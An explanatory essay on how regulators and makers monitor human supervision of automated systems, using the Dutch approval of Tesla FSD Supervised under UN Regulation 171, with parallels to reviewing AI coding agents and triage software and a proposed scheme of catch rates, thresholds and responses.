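A maker must notify the approval authority as soon as practical of any "safety-critical occurrence" it learns of. This means a collision in which someone needed medical assistance, or an airbag or similar device deployed, while the system was on or within five seconds of it being on. The maker must then investigate whether the system contributed.

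Second, at least once a year, the maker must report:

- the safety-critical occurrences it knows about
- the number of equipped cars, and the distance driven with the system active or on standby
- how often the car had to respond to a driver who seemed unavailable
- how often the system switched itself off, and why
- the share of distance driven with the driver's chosen speed limit above the one the system had determined

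If the system changes significantly during the year, the report has to separate the results from before and after the change, which could help show the effect of an update.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (Reuters, 2026) describes the approval as the first in Europe. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. RDW says sensors monitor whether drivers' eyes are on the road and their hands are available, and that drivers who are persistently inattentive temporarily lose access to the system.

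RDW itself tested the system for more than 3,000 hours and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. After the approval, RDW increased the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly for the time being. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". In late November, RDW manager Bernd van Nieuwenhoven said the authority had still not had to intervene over a relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

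The absence of serious crashes over 24 million kilometres is evidence in the system's favour, because frequent failures that drivers rarely corrected would probably have caused some. But at 95% confidence, that record is also compatible with a true rate as high as one serious crash per eight million kilometres. RDW's explanation gives no rate for similar cars without the system, so readers can't tell whether that would be good or bad.

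The June figures also come to only about 600 kilometres per car. Most of these drivers were still new to the system, and over-reliance can take months to develop. The November statement covers a longer period, but NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) notes that it gave no figures for distance or for how often drivers intervened. The headline of San Vicente's November article, *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »* (2026), cites the 24 million kilometres, although that total dates from June.

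*Netherlands* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla's own figures include three collisions in 7.0 million kilometres of non-highway driving up to 5 June. This needn't contradict RDW, because a collision that hurts nobody and deploys no airbag is not safety-critical under Regulation 171, and RDW's explanation doesn't define "relevant". The article's headline describes the system as 3.5 times safer. With only three collisions, the statistical uncertainty around that figure runs from about 1.2 to 17 times, even if the comparison is otherwise fair.

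EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026) points out that mileage without incidents measures the driver and the software together. RDW approved that combination, so it is the right thing to monitor, but incident-free mileage can't show whether drivers are still correcting errors or the software has made few so far. If the software improves while drivers pay less attention, the crash rate may stay flat until the cars meet conditions that the software handles badly, such as thick fog.

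Within a week of the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, had asked nine questions in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). They include how the car detects a driver holding a phone, how much hands-off driving slows reactions, and how RDW assessed over-reliance after days, weeks and months of use. ETSC also asked whether the monitoring duties in Regulation 171 apply at all. The question arises because some of the system's functions went beyond the rules then in force. *Kamerbrief voortgang voertuigautomatisering* (2026), a letter from the Dutch infrastructure ministry to parliament, explains that a country can exempt such functions through a European procedure.

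In June ETSC (2026) urged ministers in other EU countries not to recognise the approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered a set of questions and there was meaningful safety evidence from Dutch roads. By late November, eleven other EU countries had approved the system. Denmark was one of the first, and ETSC reported that the motoring association FDM there said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. A count of serious crashes would not include an error that a driver corrects in time.

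In its June explanation, RDW partly answers the monitoring question by saying that it follows European legislation and can impose measures on Tesla. It adds that commercially sensitive information limits what it can publish. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen De Hoop*, a record of questions in the Dutch lower house, the infrastructure minister offered to see what he could share but made no commitment. Tesla had asked for a promise of secrecy, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026).

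Judging by the regulation's list, the reports mostly measure incidents and distance, not supervision. The closest item to a measure of supervision is the count of unavailable drivers, but it includes only those who fail to respond to the car's warnings. A driver who looks up at each warning and then returns to a phone is not counted. The list leaves out the number of attention warnings, where drivers look and how often they override the system. The maker and the authority can agree on additional information, so RDW may receive some of these figures every month without the public knowing.

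Regulators have noticed the gap, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* includes a July 2025 proposal from Germany and the United Kingdom to change the reporting requirements. In December 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed reporting on manoeuvres that the system starts while the driver is disengaged. This would come much closer to measuring supervision, because it would count the times the car acted when nobody was ready to correct it.

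Tesla's cabin cameras already assess attention, so the company could report the share of driving time drivers spend looking at the road. It would need to group drivers by how long they have used the system. If each driver is attentive 95% of the time in the first three months and 85% afterwards, and the fleet grows fast enough that half the drivers are always new, the average stays at 90% even though every driver who keeps the car becomes less attentive.

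Monitoring settings is simpler. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW approved reducing the margin by which the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. The annual list already covers speeds above the limit, so later reports could show how drivers' use of this setting changed. Tesla itself asked for the change, and the public statements don't link it to the monthly reports.

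### What makers and providers can't see

Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to report serious crashes "known to the manufacturer", but a manufacturer may be unaware of many. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla largely received crash data only when an airbag or another explosive-driven restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, had deployed. The car also needed a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes American police record. A manufacturer that relied on such data alone would miss most minor collisions, which are more frequent than serious ones and could give an earlier warning.

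Some serious crashes could also go unreported, because a car can injure a cyclist without deploying its airbags, and the maker then depends on the driver, the police or an insurer to report the crash. The Dutch minister told parliament that he believed investigators routinely check whether the system was on and that crashes must be reported, so reporting may be more complete in the Netherlands than it was in the Autopilot data.

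Companies that sell AI models lack different information. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably link its API customers' requests into sessions or see whether somebody reviews the work later. Suppose two companies use the same model to write software. At one, an engineer reads every change before release, while the other releases changes automatically. Their requests to Anthropic could be identical even though their effective levels of autonomy are far apart.

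The customer can observe its own reviewers but knows less about the model. It may not learn that an update has changed the kinds of errors the model makes, or that reviewers at many other companies have also stopped catching them. To estimate the risk that an error gets through, p(1 − c), someone has to combine the provider's knowledge of errors (p) with the customer's knowledge of supervision (c).

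Customers could label each request with a session number and later report whether a person reviewed the result. Many would object to sharing details of confidential work, and a "reviewed" label doesn't show that the review was any good. Summary figures would be easier to share. A company could report that its reviewers caught 41 of 50 deliberately planted errors without revealing any code, and a car could send the share of time its driver watched the road without sending cabin video.

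### A minimum scheme

A workable scheme needs an assured catch rate, a measurement that tracks it, a threshold, an owner and a response decided in advance. The entries below are illustrative and do not come from any regulator.

| | Triage software | Coding agent | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured catch rate | 80% of serious cases ranked low | 90% of dangerous commands | 90% of the system's errors |
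| Measured proxy | 50 old cases placed in the queue | 50 planted commands that can't run | Attention in use, combined with track tests |
| Threshold | 16 misses | 10 misses | Attention below 89% |
| Owner | Hospital's patient-safety lead | Security lead at the company using the agent | Carmaker, reporting to the approval authority |
| Response if a retest confirms the lapse | A second reader for low-ranked cases | No irreversible actions without a second person's approval | Earlier warnings, then fewer permitted roads |

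The assured catch rate should be based on the risk limit. If a system errs at rate p and the approval allows harmful errors at rate h, supervisors have to catch at least 1 − h/p of the errors. With one error in 1,000 and one permitted harmful error in 10,000, the minimum catch rate is 90%. A maker that instead used its first in-use test as the baseline might adopt a rate such as 13.6%, and the scheme would then maintain supervision that was inadequate from the start.

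For driving, the proxy has two parts, because testers can't plant errors on the road. Track tests estimate how many errors an attentive driver can correct in time, and cameras estimate how often drivers are attentive. Multiplying the two figures gives the estimated catch rate. If both start at 95% and attention falls to 84%, the catch rate drops from about 90% to about 80%, and about twice as many errors get through. This estimate is reliable only if drivers are as attentive when errors occur as they are on average. They may not be, so the maker should also check where drivers were looking just before they had to intervene.

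The threshold has to allow for chance. For triage software with an assured rate of 80%, readers performing at that rate would miss ten cases in 50 on average, so the table sets the alarm at 16 misses. They would reach 16 about 3% of the time, while readers who catch only half of the cases would almost always reach it. An owner who chose the threshold after seeing the results could easily pick one that let the team pass.

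The owner needs the authority to reduce the system's autonomy, and shouldn't be the manager whose targets depend on output. If a company has asked its developers to double their output, the person responsible for meeting that target is unlikely to make a neutral decision. When the same lapse appears at many customers, the system's maker should take over, because the design is the likely cause.

The organisation also has to be able to carry out the response. A hospital that has reduced its staff because software files 8,000 of every 10,000 cases can't start reading all of them the next morning, and readers who tried would rush and miss more. The hospital would need trained readers in reserve or an agreement with another hospital, and the cost of either should be counted in the original decision to file cases automatically.
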